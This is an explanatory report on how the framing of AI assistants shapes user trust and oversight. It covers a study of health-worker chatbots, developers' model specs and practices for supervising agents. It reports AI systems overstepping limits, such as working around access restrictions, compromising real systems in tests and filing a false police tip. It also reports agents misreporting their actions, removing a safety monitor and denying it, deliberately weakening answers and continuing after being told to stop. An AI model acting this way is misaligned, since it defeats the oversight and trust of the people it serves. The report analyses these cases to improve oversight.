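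Recent screen portrayals may be shifting attention to the people who sell the technology. *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (Chow, 2026), published in TIME in November, discusses a "slew of movies about tech villains" and suggests that they could harm the industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. The surveys of film robots are a poor guide to whether this forecast will come true, because they measured sympathy for machines. An audience that comes to dislike a fictional executive may feel no differently about the machine he sells.

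Hostile portrayals also circulate as true stories. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a visual puzzle and falsely told him it was visually impaired. The essay calls this account "wildly misleading". Viewers know that the Terminator is fictional, but they do not have that reason to discount a historian's anecdote. Such stories could affect trust more than films do, though the surveys of remembered characters would not have captured them.

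Distrust of the machine and distrust of the company behind it should lead to different behaviour. Someone who thinks the machine itself is hostile has a reason to doubt everything it produces. Distrust of the company gives users a reason to withhold their medical history, but not to doubt the AI's arithmetic. It could still spread to the whole system, as it seems to have done for the 57 people who called AI a thief.

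## How AI assistants should be presented

A developer can't choose which films its users have seen, but it can choose how to describe its assistant. Suppose a pharmacy chain launches a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It could introduce the same software in four ways:

- **A caring companion or protector:** "I'm here to look after you."
- **A tool without motives:** "This software answers questions about medicines."
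- **A possible adversary:** "This system may try to mislead you."
- **A described agent, with stated aims, known failures and named limits:** "We built this chatbot to answer questions about the medicines we sell. It is usually right about standard doses but often wrong about interactions between drugs, and it can't see your prescriptions."

### Four descriptions of one assistant

The best reason to present an assistant as a companion is that people may tell it things they would not tell anyone else. The likely problem is that users will rely on it too much, although experiments on warm chatbots leave the size of that effect uncertain. The companion role suits tasks where giving up is worse than getting a mediocre answer, such as practising a language or sticking to an exercise plan. Presenting an assistant as a protector is riskier. A customer who thinks her pharmacy's chatbot is looking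 after her may expect it to warn her about a dangerous combination of drugs, even though it has no record of what she takes.

Calling the assistant a tool avoids promising goodwill that software may not have. But many people already assume that machines are competent and objective, so they may rely too much on a tool, for the same reason that people followed a faulty robot through smoke. The label also leaves out the company's motives, which matter if, for example, a pharmacy runs the assistant and earns more from its own brands. The label works best for narrow tasks with results that users can check, such as converting units or writing code that has to pass tests. It becomes less accurate as a system gains discretion over what to do.

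Describing an AI assistant as an adversary is most justified when one successful deception could do great harm and the user's job is to look for it, as with security testers. The concern is real, since OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A customer asking about cough syrup, though, can't tell from the warning which answers to doubt. She is likely to reject good advice, or to disbelieve the warning, as many participants did in the MIT experiment.

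Telling users what an AI assistant does well and badly could help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones without making them suspicious of everything. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers 80 questions about standard doses, 76 of them correctly, and 20 about drug interactions, only 4 of them correctly. A user who knows about this weakness can reject every answer about interactions and accept the rest. She will then accept 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones without judging any answer on its merits. Her d′, a measure of how well she separates right answers from wrong ones, would be about 2.5.

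Such a description helps only if the chatbot's errors are concentrated where users are told to expect them. If the chatbot were right 80% of the time on both kinds of question, the same user would accept 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and her d′ would be zero. This may be one reason reading about ChatGPT's general limitations didn't help Puppart and Aru's students. The main effect was that they rejected more right answers.

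Describing the assistant as an agent therefore suits people who repeatedly use it for important decisions, such as pharmacists or programmers, and who have time to learn its weak points. Someone with one question will probably skip the description, so the company would do better to put a warning about drug interactions next to any answer about them.

### A chatbot that health workers liked too much

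Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, compared several ways of presenting a chatbot and measured both kinds of error. In August 2024, they interviewed 61 community health workers (ASHAs) in rural Rajasthan, India. ASHAs are women who advise families in their own communities on topics such as vaccination and pregnancy. Those interviewed averaged nearly 15 years of experience, and none had used a chatbot built on a language model.

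The researchers made screenshots of four chatbots that gave the same basic advice. One gave plain information and showed a picture of a robot. Another cited what most local ASHAs do ("84% ASHAs in your block"). A third used stories about named colleagues, and the fourth gave its advice on behalf of the health department and displayed the department's emblem.

Each worker first compared two pairs of chatbots and chose the one she preferred from each pair. She then read answers to four questions and said whether she would follow each answer. About half the answers were wrong. Two questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine, and two involved a conflict between official guidance and local circumstances, such as a family that opposes a hospital birth.

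The table combines both kinds of question. The counts of accepted advice are calculated from the paper's percentages, and d′ and *c* from those counts.

| Chatbot | Times preferred, out of 61 | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 22 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) | 0.3 | −0.7 |
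| Stories about colleagues | 53 | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Health department | 11 | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2.7 | +0.1 |

The workers liked the storytelling chatbot best and accepted nearly everything it told them, right or wrong. They liked the health department's chatbot least, but they rejected almost all of its wrong advice and hardly any of its right advice. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, was 1.8 higher with this chatbot than with the plain one (margin of error about ±1.2). None of the warnings or instructions to be sceptical improved d′ nearly as much.

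In interviews, workers said the official style made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. Stories about colleagues had the opposite effect. One worker had never heard the chatbot's false claim that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later, but she accepted it because another ASHA had supposedly said the same. She thought it might be a new rule.

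The wording of the answers suggests another explanation. The four chatbots didn't make quite the same errors, and these workers were well equipped to catch the official one's. When a family opposes a hospital birth, for example, the right advice is to keep counselling them. The storytelling chatbot's wrong answer was that a colleague had stopped counselling in this situation, which could easily be true of that colleague. The official chatbot's wrong answer was that health department guidelines tell ASHAs not to insist. Experienced ASHAs have been trained in those guidelines and can recognise the claim as false.

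If that explanation is right, the general lesson for developers would be to attribute an assistant's advice to a source that the user knows or can look up. It doesn't follow that every assistant should sound official, since a new patient who doesn't know the guidelines might obey a false claim about them.

Wadhwa and colleagues also conclude that the framings had stronger effects on the harder questions, but the numbers are too small to show this. Workers accepted one of the official chatbot's 11 wrong answers to routine questions and one of 14 to harder ones. For the storytelling chatbot, the figures were 18 of 20 and 16 of 16. The workers were judging screenshots, with no patient waiting, so they may act differently on a home visit than they said they would.

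None of the four chatbots in the experiment claimed to care about users or threatened to deceive them. The storytelling chatbot was more like a companion than a protector, and the plain one was like a tool. Even so, the experiment is the best evidence that users can strongly prefer the presentation that leads them to accept the most errors.

### What developers say about their models

AI companies publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, and these cover motives more than competence. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of its models' intended behaviour, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the guidance on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and care.

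OpenAI mostly uses "care" to describe conduct, although the word sounds like a guardian framing. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Users can learn from these values what OpenAI is aiming for, but not how often the model gets drug interactions wrong.

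Parts of the Spec are specific enough to help a user predict what the model will do. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. OpenAI wants the model to raise that possibility when appropriate, but not to treat its guess about her regret as if it were her decision. The passage gives both a motive and a limit, and a user can check whether the model behaves this way. It also rules out a protector that overrides people for their own good.

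OpenAI has moved away from describing the model's personality. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, called the default style "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October update dropped most of the style rules, including sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. That may be a good objection if such instructions make a model behave better. But telling users that the model loves humanity would present it as a guardian without helping them decide which answers to check.

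Both OpenAI and Anthropic admit that their models fall short of these documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current behaviour. OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap, including that training can't cover every situation and can teach unintended behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026, contains a similar admission and a promise to report discrepancies in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These general admissions are honest, but a user who reads nothing else still doesn't know when to be careful. The system cards could be more useful if she reads them.

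OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. This claim is about the company's motives, which arguably matter more than the model's supposed feelings, but users would find it hard to verify from the answers alone.

OpenAI's Spec is mainly for people, while Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for its model, Claude. Anthropic uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. Language chosen to train a model may mislead the public about it. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* warns that the constitution's references to Claude's well-being and possible consciousness could be a problem, since seeing chatbots as conscious already affects some users psychologically.

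Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has made a related criticism. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* points out that Microsoft competes with Anthropic, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. It is unknown whether such language changes how people use Claude's advice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design had no consistent effect on trust, which is a reason not to assume that the language does harm.

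SAP, a German business-software company, has gone further than either developer in restricting guardian framings. Its AI ethics policy requires that a system "does not encourage end-users' affection and/or empathy" and makes clear to users that any social interaction is simulated. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes this rule. The rule prevents a misleading claim about motive, but it gives users no information about how competent the system is or where it fails. The ASHAs accepted more than half of the plain chatbot's wrong answers, so users can still rely too much on a system that doesn't encourage affection.

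Few large companies publicly acknowledge this risk. Saeri and colleagues examined 539 documents from 200 companies and found that only 6 of the 100 largest acknowledged overreliance and unsafe use, a category that includes emotional dependence on AI, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. They estimated that 1.5% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged overreliance and unsafe use, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 5.5%.

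These figures count every company that mentions the risk, whether or not it has a policy on it. SAP's rule counted as a mention, and so did Microsoft's advice to users of its Copilot assistant to be aware of overreliance, so public rules against encouraging affection are probably even rarer. Some companies may have internal rules they don't publish. The study also covered only companies publicly listed in December 2025, which left out OpenAI and Anthropic.

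Saeri and colleagues cite one of the most specific limits in these documents, from L'Oréal's code of ethics, which discusses a tool that recommends skin products but performs less well on certain skin tones. A customer who knew this would know whether to doubt its recommendation. But L'Oréal says employees should not put such a tool on the market, which shows that companies sometimes need to fix a failure rather than just describe it.

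### Attracting users and calibrating them

An accurate description does no good if it drives people away. The health department's chatbot led to the best decisions, but workers called it too strict and too wordy for use in the field. "It felt like it was checking me instead of helping me", one said. Another said she would feel judged if she asked a doctor or the official chatbot about menstruation and family planning, but not if she asked the storytelling chatbot. A third worker had stopped asking her supervisor about her mistakes after he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. If these workers avoid the official chatbot, they won't get its good advice.

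How much extra use would make up for worse decisions? Suppose that both chatbots are right 80% of the time and that workers accept advice at the rates in the table. For every 100 questions, the storytelling chatbot leads to about 69 right answers accepted and 19 wrong ones. The official chatbot leads to about 72 and 2. Suppose also that each accepted right answer does one unit of good and each accepted wrong answer does *k* units of harm. The net benefit per 100 questions is then:

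storytelling chatbot = 69 − 19*k*

official chatbot = 72 − 2*k*

If *k* is 1, workers would have to ask the storytelling chatbot about 1.4 times as many questions for it to do as much good overall. If *k* is 2, they would have to ask more than twice as many. When *k* exceeds about 3.6, the chatbot does more harm than good, and more use increases the harm. Wadhwa and colleagues give a reason to think *k* is high in health care. A worker who rejects correct advice falls back on her training and colleagues, while one who follows wrong advice may give the wrong dose.

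A company that judges presentations by sign-ups or satisfaction would choose the storytelling chatbot at any value of *k*. Khadpe and colleagues found, however, that the descriptions that attracted people to a chatbot were not the ones that made them want to keep using it. Neither sign-ups nor satisfaction detects wrong answers that users accept, and a user who never learns that an answer was wrong has no reason to complain.

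Wadhwa et al. suggest changing a chatbot's voice to fit the situation. A chatbot for health workers could share colleagues' stories while a worker is exploring a topic, then switch to an official voice and cite the guideline when she asks about a dose or a referral. It could also include a colleague's story and the guideline in the same answer. Wadhwa et al. tested neither idea. A worker who has come to trust the friendly voice might stop noticing the change, and the software would have to recognise when a casual question is about to lead to a decision.

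A simpler compromise is for the assistant to keep a friendly tone without claiming to care about or protect the user, and to show sources and known weaknesses next to the relevant answers. Microsoft's Copilot assistant for individuals already does part of this by listing links below text answers that draw on web pages. These links let a motivated user check an answer, but they don't show which answers most need checking.

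### A test that a developer could run

OpenAI publishes tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec, but these tests don't measure what users do with the models' answers. A company could find out whether a description of its assistant helps users by testing the description much as it would test a new feature.

The company would randomly assign new users to one of the four descriptions, or to none as a baseline. Everyone would then take the same quiz on the assistant's main subject, with the assistant giving answers the company had prepared, because live answers could vary with the user's tone and so differ between groups. The prepared answers would also have to cite the same sources in every group. Otherwise, some errors would be easier to recognise than others, as with the ASHAs.

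Participants would answer each question, see the assistant's answer and then make a final choice. The assistant might give 20 answers, half of them wrong. The company would report overreliance, underreliance, d′ and *c* for each description. A useful description would raise d′ and not only *c*.

The test would not need a huge number of people. Detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40% takes about 385 independent judgements of wrong answers in each group, by the usual standards (an 80% chance of detection at a significance level of .05). A single person's judgements tend to be alike, so they count for less than the same number from different people. The required number therefore has to be multiplied by

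1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of wrong answers per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's judgements. With ten wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8. That makes about 1,080 judgements, or 108 people per group and 540 in all. A popular assistant gains that many new users in a very short time.

After about six weeks of ordinary use, the same people would take a second quiz with new questions. Wadhwa and colleagues note that a friendly voice could become more persuasive as rapport grows, or less so as it begins to sound scripted. An official voice could stop making people pause. A single session can't show which of these changes would happen. The company should keep deliberately wrong answers out of everyday use, especially for questions about medicines, and tell participants after each quiz which answers were wrong.

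The company would also record how much each group used the assistant between the quizzes, and try to include people who had stopped using it in the second quiz. Otherwise, a description that drove away its most suspicious users could seem to have made the rest more trusting. Before seeing the results, the company should decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, so that it can't later choose the weighting that favours the most popular description. If the described agent's users have no higher d′ than the tool's users in the second quiz, the listed limits are probably too vague or people have stopped reading them. The company should then rewrite the limits and repeat the test.

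## How beliefs about AI motives affect users' oversight

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only when someone acts on it. An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks, can do harm directly by sending a message or cancelling a booking. People who delegate to an agent therefore have to supervise its actions as well as judge its answers.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan et al., 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. Suppose the user asks it to organise a busy week. She first has to set its permissions, such as whether it may cancel meetings or only suggest cancelling them. As it works, she has to notice errors, such as a call booked in the wrong time zone, and check its claims, such as that a client has agreed to meet on Thursday. She may also have to stop it before it does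 something she doesn't want.

It is hard to decide when an assistant should ask for approval. One that never asks may cancel the wrong meeting, but an assistant is hardly worth having if it asks about everything. Mirsky and colleagues add that frequent requests burden users, and that referring a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. The action may also be under way before she replies.

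### How each expectation could misdirect a user

No experiment seems to have tested how villain or guardian framings affect the way people supervise an agent, so the argument here is an inference from studies of ratings and advice.

A user who expects an AI assistant to act like a villain may refuse to let it read her email. This protects her if the assistant would have leaked her messages, but otherwise she loses useful help. The assistant may schedule her week badly because it can't see which meetings have moved, and she could then take its mistakes as a sign that she was right to be suspicious.

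She may also look for signs of bad intent, such as a strange recipient or a hidden message, and miss an ordinary mistake like a call booked in the wrong time zone. She may still assume that the assistant can read a calendar because, like the participants in the MIT experiment who were warned of manipulation, she doubts its intentions but not its ability.

Users' beliefs about an AI's motives matter less when one check can catch both bad intentions and mistakes. For example, reading an email before it goes out can reveal a leak or a wrong date. The risk of missing a problem is greater in dull work where bad intentions would leave no obvious trace, such as adding up expenses. A suspicious user may also stop the assistant whenever it does something unfamiliar, which can leave a task half done, with the old flight cancelled and no new one booked.

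A user who expects a guardian is more likely to grant broad permissions, because she thinks a caring assistant wouldn't misuse them. But narrow permissions also limit the damage from mistakes, which even a caring assistant can make. Participants in the MIT experiment who heard that the chatbot was caring rated it as more effective, so she may also stop checking its competence. When it does something odd, she may assume it has a good reason and wait to see what happens.

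An agent with good intentions may still not stop when told to. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which an assistant instructed to "do the right thing" kept working behind the scenes after a fictional chief executive in effect told it to stand down.

### Why motive is harder to calibrate than skill

A user can estimate an assistant's skill by counting. If she checks 100 typical answers and finds 20 wrong, its error rate is probably between 12% and 28%. Hostile or deceptive conduct is likely to be much rarer, so a clean record shows less than it seems to. If she has seen no misconduct in *n* tasks, and would notice a share *q* of any that occurred, she can be about 95% confident only that the true rate is below

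3 / (*n* × *q*)

In a hypothetical example, a user gives an agent 20 tasks a day for a year, or 7,300 in total, and would notice one case of misconduct in ten. If she noticed none all year, she could rule out only misconduct rates above about 1 in 240 tasks. If the agent misbehaved seven times, there would still be about a 50% chance that she noticed nothing. This calculation also assumes that misconduct is equally likely in every task, but a deceptive agent might misbehave only when nobody was watching. The developer may well also replace the model before the year ends.

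Users can also mistake deliberate underperformance for a lack of skill. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 could give deliberately weakened answers to some requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Someone who received such an answer would probably have concluded that the model wasn't very good at the task. Asking whether the model meant well would not have helped either, because the developer had chosen to weaken the answers. Anthropic revised the policy after criticism, according to *Anthropic Reveals Hidden AI Limits After Developer Outcry*.

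Even people with full records of an AI's conduct can disagree about what it means. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Virtualization Review (2026), Anthropic described the events at the time as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not pursue the aims its developers intended.

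Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) put more of the responsibility on the models. It called their actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, kept to the exercises they were given, and never tried to conceal evidence. In some cases they tried to stop the task. But when the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The two assessments are compatible, because a badly configured test and a model's misaligned actions can both contribute to the same incident. A user who sees only the outcome of an incident has much less evidence about its causes than Anthropic had.

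### What the 2026 disclosures show

Concern about AI conduct comes from real incidents as well as films. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude had worked around access restrictions, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

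According to a summary by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which a model that can't finish a task as instructed works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledges that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

Persistence fits neither the villain nor the guardian portrayal well. A persistent agent can exceed a limit without wishing anyone harm, because it is trying to finish the user's task. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example actions on randomly selected webpages. The task suggests an explanation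 without malice, though a false tip could waste detectives' time whatever the reason for it.

OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra bears more directly on honesty. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested staying within authorised scope and reporting the actions it had taken.

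These results are a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work. They don't establish that the model was hostile, because a model could also misreport its actions if its training had rewarded reports of success. They also don't show how often a user would have encountered the problem. Readers could learn of the decision from Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), which makes it sound as if the model failed a quality test, or from Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026), whose full headline also mentions cheating and makes the model sound like a villain.

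Developers are better placed than users to investigate a model's motives, because they hold the transcripts and can rerun the model under altered conditions. The 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also assigned the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as regulators. They judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to those risks.

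### How often people question a chatbot

Biswas and Lin's *Signals, Evidence, and Context* gives some idea of how much checking ordinary users do. The researchers analysed 98,007 English conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, mostly with ChatGPT but also with Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Users had either shared them publicly or agreed to their collection.

A language model classified users' first reply to each answer. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. The researchers counted a reply as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), as challenging if it disputed the answer, and as accepting if the user carried on. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these cases. The rate was 30.3% in the publicly shared conversations and 25.2% in the others.

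We can't tell from that figure whether people check too little, because the researchers didn't assess which answers were wrong, and someone who continued the conversation may have looked the answer up elsewhere. The figure also excludes conversations that ended after an answer. One person reviewed a sample of the replies that the model had classified as checking or challenging and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

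Scrutiny also varied widely. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged at least 71% of those replies. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help fell into this group, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. Suspicious users could explain some of the difference, but so could worse answers, or errors that are easier to spot because the code doesn't run. The researchers had no information about what users thought of the AI's motives.

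About 32% of the chatbots' answers invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The detection software mistook some other wording for appeals to authority, and the saved records may omit links that users saw on screen. Even so, users who accept an answer because it mentions "research" often have no source in front of them to check.

### What Article 14 requires

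Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that employers use to screen job applicants and those that banks use to assess borrowers. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

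Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules protect job applicants ranked by an AI, but not people who ask a general chatbot to plan a holiday.

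The Act originally applied these requirements from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has moved to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 mentions excessive trust but not excessive distrust. Its requirements that overseers be able to understand the system and interpret its output could reduce both, since an overseer who knows what a system does well has less reason to dismiss it. But Article 14 also explicitly allows her to disregard the output, and it doesn't require her to consider whether she is rejecting too many correct outputs.

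The omission is understandable in a law meant to prevent harm from AI, because rejecting an output usually returns the decision to a person, but an overseer who dismisses a correct warning about a patient can also endanger the patient's health. A hospital could comply with the wording on automation bias by telling its staff to be wary. In the experiments by Peters and Scharlau and by Puppart and Aru, such instructions did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

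### Practices that don't depend on the user's picture of the AI

A user doesn't have to settle what an agent wants before deciding how to supervise it. One approach is to fix the checks in advance according to the stakes. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error > cost of the check

If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of bookings, and a two-minute check catches 80% of the mistakes, checking saves time on average when a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes. The user should estimate the error rate from past checks, because her opinion of the agent's character would influence a guess. She should check every payment or message that could do serious harm even once, since a clean record can't rule out rare misconduct.

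The evidence for fixed checks is indirect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research suggesting that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, may curb overreliance but takes effort. Srinivasan and Thomason found that a ten-second wait reduced overreliance among people whose trust was high. Neither result shows that people will keep to a rule for months. A user who has to approve too many actions may also start approving them without looking.

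Independent sources are useful because asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" only questions the same system that made the claim. Berger and colleagues found that decisions were more accurate when a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, settled disagreements between a person and an AI. Similarly, for systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

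Links are a weaker safeguard. According to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when they provide only weak support for the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. A user checking whether a client has agreed to Thursday is therefore better off opening the client's message than relying on the assistant's summary.

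Logs let people find conduct they missed when it happened. Two of the organisations affected by Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had not noticed the activity, according to Axios, and Anthropic found it by searching transcripts. But the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other cases as severe.

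Claude was helping to check the conduct of other Claude models, which is a reason to also value outside reviewers. An ordinary user can read her agent's log herself because it is short. The log should come from the email program's sent folder or the bank statement, because the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that an agent's own report may leave things out.

Restricting an agent to reversible actions limits the damage when other checks fail. A user can let an agent write drafts but not send them, archive files but not delete them, and book only refundable tickets. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that users be able to limit an agent's tools and the scope of its tasks without having to specify every action, and that systems consider reversibility when deciding whether to act or ask first.

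The false tip in Philadelphia illustrates the point, although no experiment seems to have tested it. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the agent had only been able to save drafts, a person could have deleted the tip before it reached the police. Saving drafts helps only if someone reads them before sending them, and no setting can undo the disclosure of a medical record after the agent has sent it.
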